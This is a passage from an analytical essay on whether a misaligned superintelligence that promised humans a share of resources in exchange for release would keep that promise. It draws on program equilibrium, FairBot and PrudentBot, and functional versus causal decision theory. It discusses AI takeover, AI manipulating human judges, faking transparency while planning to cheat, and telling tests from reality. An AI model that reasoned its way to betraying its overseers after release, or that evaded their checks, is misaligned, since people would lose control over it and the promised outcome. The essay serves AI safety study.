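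*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers trained them to talk like honourable humans and this way of talking still controls much of what they do. But it expects the arrangement, like many other fixes, to fail in a superintelligence, and it doubts that a young AI's promise would bind the more capable system it becomes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether honourable behaviour in today's models would survive a large increase in ability. The essay gives reasons to worry about this but does not show that the behaviour must disappear.

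Imitating humans exactly would still not be enough. The students in California and Jena kept 73% to 79% of their promises when breaking one would have gained them about the price of a sandwich. Coleman's rule would require a chance of payment above 10/11, or about 91%, even if the promisee stood to lose only ten times what she stood to gain.

### What a kept promise reveals about a language model

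A language model can play the same games as the students. If it keeps a promise in a single game, after reading that nobody will ever find out, this counts against the view that it keeps promises purely for the sake of reputation. It does not reveal which other motive is at work. A clearer test would vary two things separately: whether the promisor made a promise, and whether the promisee trusted him on an accurate forecast or would have trusted anyone. If breach is secret and the amount owed is modest, each motive predicts a different pattern of payment:

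| Motive for paying | Promise, accurate forecast | Promise, trusts anyone | No promise, accurate forecast | No promise, trusts anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | No | No | No | No |
| Policy-level reason | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Valuing one's word | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Generosity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two middle cases are the most informative. If a model pays a promisee who would have trusted anyone, but only when it has made a promise, it is not following a policy-level reason. A model is not simply keeping its word if it pays an accurate forecaster to whom it promised nothing. A habit of keeping promises would produce the same row as valuing them, so researchers would also have to check whether the model still paid after working out that it would lose nothing by breaking its promise.

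Such results would be harder to interpret than Vanberg's. The students in his experiment gave up real money, whereas a model that hands over four points in a written game may lose nothing that affects its later choices. Whoever tells the model that nobody is watching will also read its answer, so a model that recognised the test would still have an audience. A model might also repeat a familiar answer, because its training text may include these experiments and the philosophical debate about them.

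Another weakness of questions about Newcomb's problem is that they don't test whether a model would act on a policy-level reason after it has already received the benefit. A model that recommends taking only the opaque box has just endorsed such a reason in a well-known puzzle. Parfit's hitchhiker might give the same answer in the desert and still refuse to pay the driver once they reach the city.

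## Can the promisee's trust depend on what the promisor will later do?

In Parfit's hitchhiker, we assume that the driver reads travellers with 99% accuracy. We can't assume that a human will read an AI that well, especially if the AI will be far more capable than she is by the time it has to keep its promise. If she can't tell at all which AIs will keep their promises, her trust has zero sensitivity to what the AI will later do. We can work out what she would need to know by starting with the easiest case, in which both parties are computer programs and each can read the other's code before acting.

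### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which two people each write a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose both people submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one person submits a different program instead, the other person's program defects, and the person who switched gets at best the payoff from mutual defection. Neither person therefore has a reason to switch, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

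Comparing two texts can therefore support cooperation in a game played only once, without anyone having to learn the outcome. The program always cooperates with a copy of itself and never with anything else, so its sensitivity is 1.

But the copy test is easy to fail. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program defects against a version of itself that differs only by a programmer's comment. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two AIs that manage charitable funds. Each may need code specific to its own fund's causes, and then the two could never pass the test.

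A more flexible program might simulate the other one to predict its choice. If both programs do this, the simulations nest forever and neither program acts. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a remedy that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. His program cooperates without running a simulation 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations runs for about 100 steps on average before one cooperates without simulating, and that choice is copied back up the chain. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 1% of the time, so sensitivity is 0.99.

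In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to describe what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only truths, no program can defect against FairBot and still get its cooperation.

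When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose we can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. The theorem shows that the statement then has a proof. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, and so both do. We can prove this much just by reading their code, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof and both FairBots cooperate. The argument doesn't work as well for mutual defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and defects only when it lacks one.

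The two FairBots cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other and their programmers used different languages. Real programs can't search through proofs for ever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, explains that two copies with a limited search still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect against that program and lose nothing. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The proof of defection needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic cannot rule out such a proof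 without that axiom.

Each row shows what a program does when it meets the program at the top of the column:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot's second proof checks for sensitivity by establishing that the other program would have refused to trust a promise-breaker. A promisor that reasoned like PrudentBot would keep its promise to a promisee who could tell keepers from breakers, and cheat one who trusted everybody.

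A program that can read its opponent's code can still be exploited if it cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open question of what happens when such a program plays a version of FairBot with the same limit on the length of proofs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof about the swapped programs, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the more trusting program cooperates. A human who releases an AI unless she can prove that it will betray her is following the trusting program's rule.

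### What a promisee can see

The promise game is simpler than these games in that only the promisee needs to make a forecast, because before the promisor has to act, he will know whether she trusted him. But FairBot can prove things about everything the other program might do. The developer of an AI model has all its parameters but cannot deduce from them what it will decide in a new situation, let alone what a more capable successor would decide.

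Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can swap his program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, reading programs doesn't change which outcomes are stable, so players in a prisoner's dilemma again both defect. A promisee faces a similar problem if the promisor could become someone who would break the promise without looking any different to her. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other, so imperfect information can still be useful.

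Testing an AI's behaviour may not show what it will later do. Duclaux and colleagues note that someone who observes a program only on a set of test inputs can't detect a change in what it does on any other input. Tests can deter a breach only if the promisor can't tell the real situation from a test. Developers can tell an AI that it has taken over the world and see whether it keeps its promises, but an AI that had really taken over would have a great deal of evidence that no earlier test could have given it.

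### Releasing an AI on a guess

Soares imagined people who would release an AI because they guessed it had a 50% chance of giving them half the universe. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that decides in much the same way. It adds up the probabilities of all the possible opponents that would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. Unlike FairBot, it can lose to a defector that looks like a cooperator.

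The people in the example may be good judges of AIs in general. Suppose that a developer's methods could have produced any of 100 AIs:

| | Would keep the promise | Would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks trustworthy | 45 | 5 |
| Looks suspicious | 10 | 40 |

If she releases an AI only when it looks trustworthy, she releases 82% of the AIs that would keep their promise and 11% of those that would break it. This suggests a sensitivity of 0.86, which is more than enough for a promise of half the universe.

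But sensitivity concerns one particular promisor. Suppose an AI looks trustworthy and its plans for the distant future don't affect anything the developer can see. It would look the same if it were a breaker, and she would still release it, so its sensitivity is zero. If all 45 trustworthy-looking keepers are in this position and have only a policy-level reason to keep their promises, each will conclude that its sensitivity is zero and break its promise. Her figures would be accurate only for AIs that had some other reason to keep their word.

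Soares makes the same distinction. He accepts that humans who inspected many AIs would probably approve of the well-intentioned ones more often. But an AI deciding whether to keep its promise has to consider whether humans would have refused to release *it*, with the rest of its code unchanged, if it had been going to break that promise.

Pressure to release an AI lowers sensitivity further. If Anyone Builds It describes a laboratory that knows a reckless rival will build a superintelligence in two months that will kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI. Both the laboratory and its AI would benefit from a deal. If refusing the deal means certain death, the laboratory should release even a suspicious-looking AI, since a 20% chance that it will keep its promise is better than no chance. A laboratory that reasons this way would release all 100 AIs in the table, and none of them would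 then have a policy-level reason to keep its promise. The AI would have a better reason to keep a promise to someone who could safely refuse the deal.

### Honest salesmen and broken cars

*If Anyone Builds It* compares the humans to someone buying a used car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The salesman asks for $8,000 and insists that it works. A buyer who can't tell whether that's true should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80%.

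Suppose nine in ten of the salesmen's past customers got working cars. That record is a poor guide for a buyer who knows nothing about cars, because it includes customers who would have noticed a fault. Most of the salesmen in the comparison are cleverer than the buyer and can tell whether he knows anything about cars. If he doesn't, they offer him a broken one. The essay expects a realistic AI to resemble a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats anyone who looks gullible. PrudentBot treats other programs the same way.

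An AI could explain why it will keep its promise, or offer humans tools for analysing its parameters, but an AI that would later break its promise could give the same explanation and offer tools that produced false reassurance. An argument or tool makes humans' trust more sensitive to what the AI will later do only if a promise-breaking AI would have been less likely to offer it, or if humans can check it well enough to find the flaw in such an AI's version. Soares expects a superintelligence to manipulate its human judges long before they could complete any such check.

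A car buyer can hire a mechanic, and humans might likewise ask a weaker AI that they already trust to inspect a stronger one. But a mechanic looks for faults that exist on the day of the sale, whereas the stronger AI may not yet have decided to break its promise when it is inspected.

### The AI that promises and the AI that pays

A young AI might sincerely promise half the universe and be wrong about what it will later do. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that we should think of the AI that makes the promise and the superintelligence it becomes as different people. Most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. The essay presents this analogy cautiously, but argues that it captures a real difference between sincerely making a promise and deciding later, with far more understanding, whether to keep it.

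If humans can inspect only the young AI, the young AI has to predict what the superintelligence will do, and humans have to judge whether the young AI believes its own promise. Suppose each step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. The humans' forecast is right if both steps are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), for a total of 68%. A promise of half the gain requires an accuracy of 66.7%, so 68% is barely enough. If each step were right 75% of the time, the forecast would be right only 62.5% of the time, and the superintelligence should break its promise.

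Better lie detectors would only help humans read the young AI's beliefs. Even if humans could read them perfectly, their forecast would be no better than the AI's prediction of its own future conduct. The young AI might find that prediction very hard, because the superintelligence it becomes may have revised its aims and found arguments that the young AI never considered.

A commitment that survived these changes would help, and *If Anyone Builds It* grants, for the sake of argument, that the young AI could make one. But humans would still have to distinguish an AI that had made such a commitment from one that was lying or mistaken about having made it. Being able to bind itself therefore gives the AI no policy-level reason to do so unless humans can see that it has.

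### One star system instead of half the universe

A superintelligence that promised much less than half the universe could have a reason to keep its promise even if the promisee's forecast were much less sensitive to whether it would. Soares puts a single star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. If the superintelligence had promised only that much, it would have a reason to hand it over as long as being the kind of agent that breaks the promise would have made its release even very slightly less likely.

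Suppose the superintelligence looks back and gives a probability *e* to the idea that humans would have detected and refused a breaker. Otherwise, it thinks, they would have released it whatever it planned to do. Sensitivity is then equal to *e*. To be justified in breaking its promise, the superintelligence has to be sure enough that humans were not tracking its choice to push *e* below the share it owes. We can express that level of confidence as a number of coin tosses, because a run of *n* heads has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ:

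| Share owed | *e* must be below | Equivalent run of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 1 |
| One millionth | 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| One trillionth | 10⁻¹² | 40 |
| One star system | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 |

Soares, who puts the last figure at about 75, thinks a superintelligence could become this confident. People find such tiny probabilities hard to take seriously, but a superintelligence could use a star's worth of resources to study how humans make decisions. If the humans never examined the part of the AI that determined its later choice, records of their work might also make this very clear.

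An updateless AI, which chooses its whole policy in advance, can still make payment depend on evidence it finds after its release. It could adopt the policy of paying only if it later discovers that humans had been tracking its choice. Humans who were not tracking its choice would release an AI with this policy as readily as any other, so if its later evidence is reliable, the AI still has no reason to pay them.

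A commenter on Soares's essay agrees that decision theory will not get humans a large part of the universe, but thinks Soares fails to rule out a very small part. The commenter thinks misaligned AIs are somewhat likely to devote between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources to what existing humans want, but might still kill a huge number of people in a conflict or in a race with other AIs. An AI that set aside these resources would not necessarily be keeping a promise, since part of the argument for doing so concerns trade with parties other than the humans who released the AI.

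Extreme confidence that an engineer never opened a particular file doesn't justify equal confidence that nothing connected her decision with the AI's policy, because she might have had a hunch that was very slightly more reliable than chance. The AI would also need to be almost certain that it understood which connections count, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working this out. So Soares's claim about 75 coin tosses is less secure than his argument about half the universe.

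However, faint connections may favour breakers instead. A breaker can devote all its effort to getting released, while a keeper may volunteer doubts about itself that alarm people. If humans were even slightly more likely to release breakers, sensitivity would be negative and the AI would have no policy-level reason to pay anything. Another commenter suggests that some AIs might see links between their own decisions and almost everyone else's, but compares the effect to shuffling a deck that is already random. The AI might pay something, but humans could not count on it.

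How the AI values additional resources could matter more than these tiny probabilities. So far we have assumed that half the resources are worth half as much to it. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to it, starting from one star system. There are 24 such increases between one star system and everything within reach. By giving up half of everything, the AI would lose 0.3 of one increase, or about 1.25% of its total gain. It would then have a reason to hand over that half to humans even if their forecasts were right only 50.4% of the time. Soares accepts that an AI with diminishing returns would lose less by giving up a star system, though he still guesses that it would not give one up.

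### Making the promisor easier to read

If humans would really refuse to bargain with an AI they couldn't understand, an AI that meant to keep its promise would benefit from making itself easier to understand. One commenter thinks small bargains would work if humans were immune to manipulation and could fully understand any AI that tried to be clear. Soares agrees that the incentive exists, but he thinks the AI would have an even stronger incentive to seem clear while planning to cheat.

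Openness alone does not prevent deception. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted programs to play games in which players could read each other's code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others were deceptive.

Mathematical proof is a more promising route for a weak promisee, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues verified their results with Lean, software that mechanically checks every step of a proof. A person can rely on such a check without being able to find the proof. In principle, a superintelligence could prove to much less capable humans that it would keep its word, and one that would break its word could not produce a valid proof that it would keep it.

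To prove that an AI will keep its promise, somebody would have to write down exactly what it promised. "Cooperate" is a single output of a short program, but "use half the universe for a future that humans would consider wonderful" has no agreed mathematical definition. The proof would also have to cover a system that rewrites itself and acts in a physical world that humans can describe only approximately. A weaker mind can sometimes use a proof to verify a stronger one, but there is not yet a way to do so for this promise.

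Humans might also be able to predict the AI by reasoning about what any intelligent agent would do in its place. In an early discussion of these theories, Yudkowsky argued that smart players would not adopt a policy of defecting whenever nobody could see them, because simpler players would foresee it and defect too. A commenter on Soares's essay took this to mean that humans should be able to cooperate with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the simpler players he had in mind could still simulate the others faithfully in almost every respect, and that he had not meant humans.

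Humans' trust might still depend somewhat on whether the AI would keep its promise, because they can reason about promises in general. If every argument for keeping promises after a takeover were bad, careful people might notice this and refuse to release any AI. But this reasoning affects the release only if the people who control it act on their conclusions. Soares expects a bureaucratic process to release the AI because competitors are close behind. Such a process would release it whatever philosophers had concluded.

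Researchers who study deals with misaligned AIs mostly prefer bargains that humans can check at once, such as payment for evidence of past sabotage. A promise not to take over is harder to rely on, partly because almost every copy of the AI would have to keep it in every high-stakes situation for a long time, and current models can behave quite differently when the prompt changes. Researchers are developing tools to detect particular beliefs from a model's internal activity. These could help humans judge whether a young AI believes its own promise, but not whether the superintelligence it becomes will agree. They may also become less useful if future models store their memories in a form that humans can't read.

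Soares also objects to relying on a bargain even if humans could verify it. To verify it, they would have to find the AI's commitment among its other motives, check that nothing would override it, and confirm that it referred to what they actually wanted. He thinks people who could do all this could more easily build an AI that helped them without a bargain. They could also keep the untrustworthy AI switched off unless it designed a new AI that they could see would give them 99.9% of the universe and use the rest for the first AI's goals. The first AI would then have to do its part before anyone released anything.

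This objection is plausible, but it assumes that people who can tell whether an AI is trustworthy can also build a trustworthy one. Recognising such an AI might be easier than making one, just as checking a proof is easier than finding it. Even so, humans who could recognise one would do better to ask for the new design than to accept a promise, because they could inspect the design while they still had the power to reject it.

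## Once the forecast is settled, is there still a reason to pay?

Suppose a promisee can read an AI perfectly. She forecasts that it will keep its promise, so she releases it, and it becomes a singleton. When the promise falls due, she has already made her forecast, so paying would cost the AI *c* without changing whether she trusted it.

A critic can object that prediction has the same last-period problem as reputation. Reputation gives the promisor no reason to keep a promise in the last round, and being predicted seems to give none after the last forecast, when nobody will decide again whether to trust the promisor.

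### From the last round to the last forecast

Suppose ten promisees deal with a promisor in turn, and each reads his character just before she decides whether to trust him. He always chooses the act with the best effects from then on, and he can't bind himself in advance. Once the tenth promisee has read him, he gains nothing by paying, so he would keep the whole 10. She foresees this and refuses. Since she will refuse whatever he does earlier, he gains nothing by paying the ninth promisee either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier promisee, back to the first, as it did to the chain store's 20 towns, so nobody trusts him.

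Defenders of functional decision theory reply that the tenth promisee refused only because she foresaw the promisor's argument for keeping the money. She would have trusted a promisor who rejected that argument. They apply the same reasoning to the AI. If its reasoning ended in a breach, a perfect reader would have seen this and never released it, so the AI cannot break its promise after release.

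The critic will answer that the AI can see it is already free and that nothing stops it from withholding what it owes. Both sides accept these facts but disagree about what the AI should hold fixed when it considers breaking its promise. A causal decision theorist holds the release fixed and concludes that, if the AI broke its promise, the promisee would turn out to have misread it, while a functional decision theorist holds her accuracy fixed and concludes that she would never have released it.

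The charge is therefore right about a promisor who treats the forecast as fixed when deciding whether to pay. For one who doesn't, a last forecast differs from a last round without a predictor, where keepers and breakers have the same opportunities and breakers end up with more. If the promisee predicts well, most breakers never get the opportunity.

This reply can hold even if the forecast is imperfect. The promisee might have refused to release an AI that would break its promise, or she might have released it anyway, in which case a breach simply saves it *c*. As long as the AI doesn't know which is true, it can weigh the chance that being a breaker would have prevented its release against saving *c*. The reply is harder to defend once the AI has found out.

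### A one-in-ten chance of being understood

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the promisee can tell keepers from breakers perfectly. Otherwise she guesses, and trusts half of the AIs she meets regardless of their policy. If the AI's policy is to pay, she trusts it with probability *a* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If its policy is to break its promise, she trusts it with probability *b* = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sensitivity is 1 − 0.45/0.55, or about 0.18, so a policy of paying is better if the AI owes less than about 18% of its gain.

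If the AI is a keeper, she trusts it in 55 cases out of 100, and in 10 of those 55 she would have refused it had it been a breaker. An AI that knows only that she trusted it can therefore put the chance that its policy made the difference at 10/55, the same 18%.

Suppose that, long after its release, the AI finds the promisee's notes and learns that she was guessing. If it updates on this, it concludes that she would have trusted it half the time either way, and it pays nothing. An updateless AI follows the policy that looked best when the chance was still 10%, despite what it has learned. An AI that follows the rule of Yudkowsky and Soares does the same.

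But the best policy need not include paying a promisee who was guessing. That depends on what a perfect reader would have accepted. She might refuse any AI that would stop paying on discovering that its promisee had guessed. Or she might care only whether it would pay her. If the AI gains 10 from trust and owes 1, its policies have these values:

| Policy | Perfect reader demands that it pay guessers too | Perfect reader cares only about her own payment |
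|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Pay only a perfect reader | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Never pay | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the first column, an updateless AI pays any debt up to 18% of its gain, even to a promisee it knows was guessing. It would cooperate with Soares's rock for the same reason, if enough other opponents insisted on cooperation. In the second column, the AI pays only a promisee who reads it perfectly, so a guessing promisee gets nothing, as she would from an AI that updates.

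A perfect reader has little reason to be so demanding, because an AI that pays only perfect readers will pay her. Insisting would benefit her only if the AI might wrongly conclude that she had guessed. Suppose the records would mislead it this way one time in a hundred, and she can foresee when. An updateless AI that finds records of guesswork then has a reason to pay, but only if it owes less than about 0.2% of its gain. This gives a superintelligence with good evidence that humans had guessed no reason to hand over half the universe.

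An updateless agent normally acts on what it learns. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches and has since learned that he prefers hummus. If he had to do whatever looked best beforehand, he would order avocado. In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski answers that the best policy beforehand was to order whichever sandwich he turned out to prefer. An updateless agent sets aside what it has learned only when the outcome also depends on how it would have acted in other situations, as when someone has predicted its response.

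### Which prior, and why keep to it?

How much an updateless AI would pay depends on its prior, the probabilities it held before the evidence arrived. The 18% limit applies to an AI that started with a 10% chance that the promisee could read it. If it had started with 1%, it would pay up to about 2% of its gain, and with 50%, up to two thirds. It would hand over half of its gain only if it had started above one third.

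The date of this prior also matters. An AI that had read about the state of research on inspecting AI models before it made its promise might already be almost certain that humans couldn't read it. A prior from before it knew anything about its makers might give much more weight to being understood. Demski argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to face it, since this determines the probabilities by which to judge a policy. In the example those probabilities are given, but training doesn't give an AI a dated list of probabilities, so someone would have to say which of its earlier states of ignorance counts.

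An agent that already reasons updatelessly will keep doing so, because it would judge the option of abandoning its old policy by the same prior and reject it. But this gives a singleton no reason to keep its old policy if it judges its options by what it knows now. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an online essay, makes a similar distinction in its comments. Updatelessness is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value under a given prior, but there are also reasons against it, including that updateless agents probably do worse on average.

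DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, adds that updating on evidence works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent that had learned to update everywhere else would have to resist the habit when it mattered most and work out in retrospect what would have been best before it knew anything. He grants that this may be easier for AIs than for people. He also notes that others might not believe an agent that claimed to reason this way, because they would not expect it to.

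### Deciding when nothing is uncertain

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a man who can save himself from ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows he will never face such a choice again. Functional decision theory tells him to refuse, because he probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if he were the kind of man who refuses. Schwarz thinks this advice is insane, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A singleton could likewise argue that not having been released is no longer an option. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

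One defender of the theory responded that the victim can't assume he is real. He might be the imaginary victim in the blackmailer's forecast, whose refusal would persuade her not to make the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him imaginary.

MacAskill turns the same intuition into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Someone who knows exactly what situation they are in and what each act will bring them should choose the act that brings them the most. Under this principle, a singleton that is certain of its supremacy and of what payment would cost should pay nothing, even to a promisee who had predicted its behavior accurately.

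He illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn him to death. The right one is empty and costs him $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in the left box because she forecast that he would take the right one. If she had forecast that he would take the left one, both boxes would be empty. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, even though he can see the bomb in it.

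This is less strange as a policy. Someone who always takes the right box loses $100 every time, while someone who always takes the left box loses nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens with probability 10⁻²⁴. Taking the left box is therefore better on average unless death is worse for the chooser than losing $10²⁶. Demski defends the recommendation on these grounds. The case as described includes other possible outcomes, and he thinks we should judge the choice by their chances too.

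Bomb is a strong objection to judging every act by the policy behind it, but someone can refuse to take the left box and still keep promises. The man who burns to death would have been better off without his commitment, so keeping it fails Gauthier's test. Paying the driver passes easily, because the hitchhiker is better off for having committed to it. But Gauthier's theory still has to answer Parfit's and MacIntosh's objections.

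### Who actually does better?

Schwarz doubts that functional decision theorists get more of what they want, because this depends on how we measure success. Among promisors who have already won the promisee's trust, breakers earn 10 and keepers earn 6. Keepers do better only if we also count the breakers whom the promisee turned away. He accepts that counting them can be reasonable, for example when an engineer is designing an agent to do well over its whole life. But he thinks the right test is to compare the theories across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and he expects causal decision theory to do best.

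Schwarz's example of Procreation is meant to show that functional decision theory can do badly even by the engineer's measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So the theory tells him to have children. A commenter objected that the father must then have had children for the same reason, as must his father before him, and that no first ancestor could have started this chain. Schwarz answered that he didn't mean the link between father and son to be certain, and that he could see no statistical sense in which functional decision theorists did better here.

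*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, another online critique, describes a hypothetical government that tortures anyone who believes in functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would dismiss this case as unfair, like the predictor who rewards alphabetical choices. But MacAskill points out that nobody has defined which problems count as "fair", the ones where functional decision theory is supposed to outperform other theories.

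He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems are running the same reasoning. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign marks positive numbers there, and different things if it marks negative numbers, as it does here. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right. If the same is true of an AI and the person who predicted its behavior, then whether the AI owes her anything may depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

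Demski acknowledges that these problems are serious, but thinks other decision theories also face them once the agent is a program that can prove things about its own behaviour. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends functional decision theory, but still relies on the idea that two systems can depend on the same decision function, which MacAskill questions. One of the paper's cases is meant to show that the best act can be causally dominated, meaning that another act has better effects whatever the facts turn out to be. Paying after the promisee has performed is dominated in this way.

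The simplest argument for breaking the promise is that people shouldn't choose an act they know will leave them worse off than an available alternative. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. This is a problem for causal decision theory, which appears to violate some attractive principles for sequences. A causal decision theorist can't easily require each act to be the best available without requiring the same of a sequence.

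Like Parfit, MacAskill thinks it can be rational to have a disposition that leads to irrational acts, such as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. That may be enough for ordinary people, who can't change their characters from one moment to the next. But his reasons for being cooperative are that people will face more such dilemmas, that past cooperation brings them new opportunities, and that others can tell what sort of person they are. None of these applies to a singleton after the last forecast, so on his view it should stop being trustworthy if it can.

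### Binding oneself before the forecast

A causal decision theorist who will meet a perfect reader tomorrow would bind himself today, because this raises his expected payoff from 0 to 6. DiGiovanni stresses that such an agent needs no special theory of rationality to cooperate. For instance, it can adopt a conditional program like Tennenholtz's, which causally influences the other player when that player reads it.

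*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes doing this once and for all. A person resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, including in situations she hasn't thought of. The essay calls this the "great commitment" and says it gives the same recommendations as functional decision theory. She can pay the driver at the cash machine while admitting that paying is irrational. In the essay's version of Bomb, a man who has made the commitment weeps, reaches for the safe box and finds he can't take it, because that would betray his past self.

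This makes his behaviour easier to understand, but it changes the explanation. He now dies out of loyalty to his past self, much as other people keep a promise because they value their word. A singleton that felt no such loyalty and could undo its commitment would have no reason to stick to it. The commitment works on a purely causal agent only if it constrains what the agent does later.

The timing of a causal agent's commitment also matters. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each copy and mutual defection 1. A program that follows causal decision theory will rewrite itself to cooperate if it can do so before being copied, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, each copy will leave itself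 unchanged, because it treats the other's choice as independent of its own, even though the two are identical and will make the same choice.

A causal agent that rewrites itself will therefore honour only those forecasts that the rewriting helped to cause. Suppose developers save a copy of an AI in March. In April the AI rewrites itself to keep its promises to anyone who forecasts them accurately, and in May it promises to pay if they release it. Everything depends on which version they study:

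- If they examine the rewritten AI in May and trust it because of what they find, it has a reason to pay. The April rewrite caused them to see a keeper.
- If they study only the March copy, work out that it would rewrite itself, and predict what its successor would do, the successor has no reason to pay. Nothing the AI did in April could affect what was already in the March copy.

In both cases the developers make an accurate forecast after the rewrite, and in the second they may even foresee the breach. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an encyclopedia entry on the agent a causal decision theorist would build to replace itself, describes the same gap in Newcomb's problem. The replacement takes one box if the predictor examined the replacement, and two if the predictor examined only the original and worked out what it would build. Any further agents the replacement builds follow the same rule, so later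 rewriting doesn't cancel its commitments or extend them to older forecasts.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this gap could be costly. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher steals an AI's original code and considers releasing a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI would pay. After he steals the code but before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. A causal AI declines, because rewriting itself now can't change the code he stole. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher works this out from the code, releases the virus and collects his money.

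When a causal agent binds itself, it gains no reason to keep an earlier promise to someone who already trusted it based on what it was like before. It would keep such a promise only if breaking it would make the agent lose the trust of someone who had yet to examine it. A singleton no longer needs anyone's trust, so it would not have this reason.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that the gap hardly matters for people, because nobody predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to notice it. But an AI's developers had its parameters before it could change itself, and may have kept copies from throughout its training. People who want a causal AI to keep its word should therefore examine the version that has already bound itself, and release it only if they find the commitment there, though they would still face all the difficulties of reading it.

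### What competition and training favour

DiGiovanni is very sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he doubts that anything clearly selects for agents that reason updatelessly. If such agents gained more wealth and power than others, we might expect a victorious AI to be one of them. But a causal agent can gain just as much from the problems it expects to face by committing in advance to take one box. It can still take both boxes when no commitment of its own could have influenced the predictor.

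A commenter, interstice, objected that causal agents that keep making such commitments are effectively functional decision theorists, and that those that don't will end up with fewer resources. DiGiovanni replied that selection favours agents whose visible character leads others to treat them well. This is different from favouring agents who do what would have helped them if they could have influenced others, when they couldn't. A promisor who pays a discerning promisee might belong to the first group, but a singleton that pays humans who were only guessing belongs to the second and gets nothing in return for the resources it gives away.

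They also disagree about how often the difference matters. DiGiovanni discusses Soares's argument that people constantly reveal how they make decisions, so ordinary life is full of problems like Newcomb's. For example, a job candidate who is going to be bold will seem confident, and the interviewer will respond to this. DiGiovanni thinks causal reasoning handles the case well enough. If the candidate resolves before the interview to be bold, his resolve makes him seem confident. If he arrives without that resolve and comes across as shy, acting boldly at the end won't change the impression he has already made. Similarly, an AI gains from becoming trustworthy before humans examine it, but this doesn't show that it gains anything by paying them afterwards.

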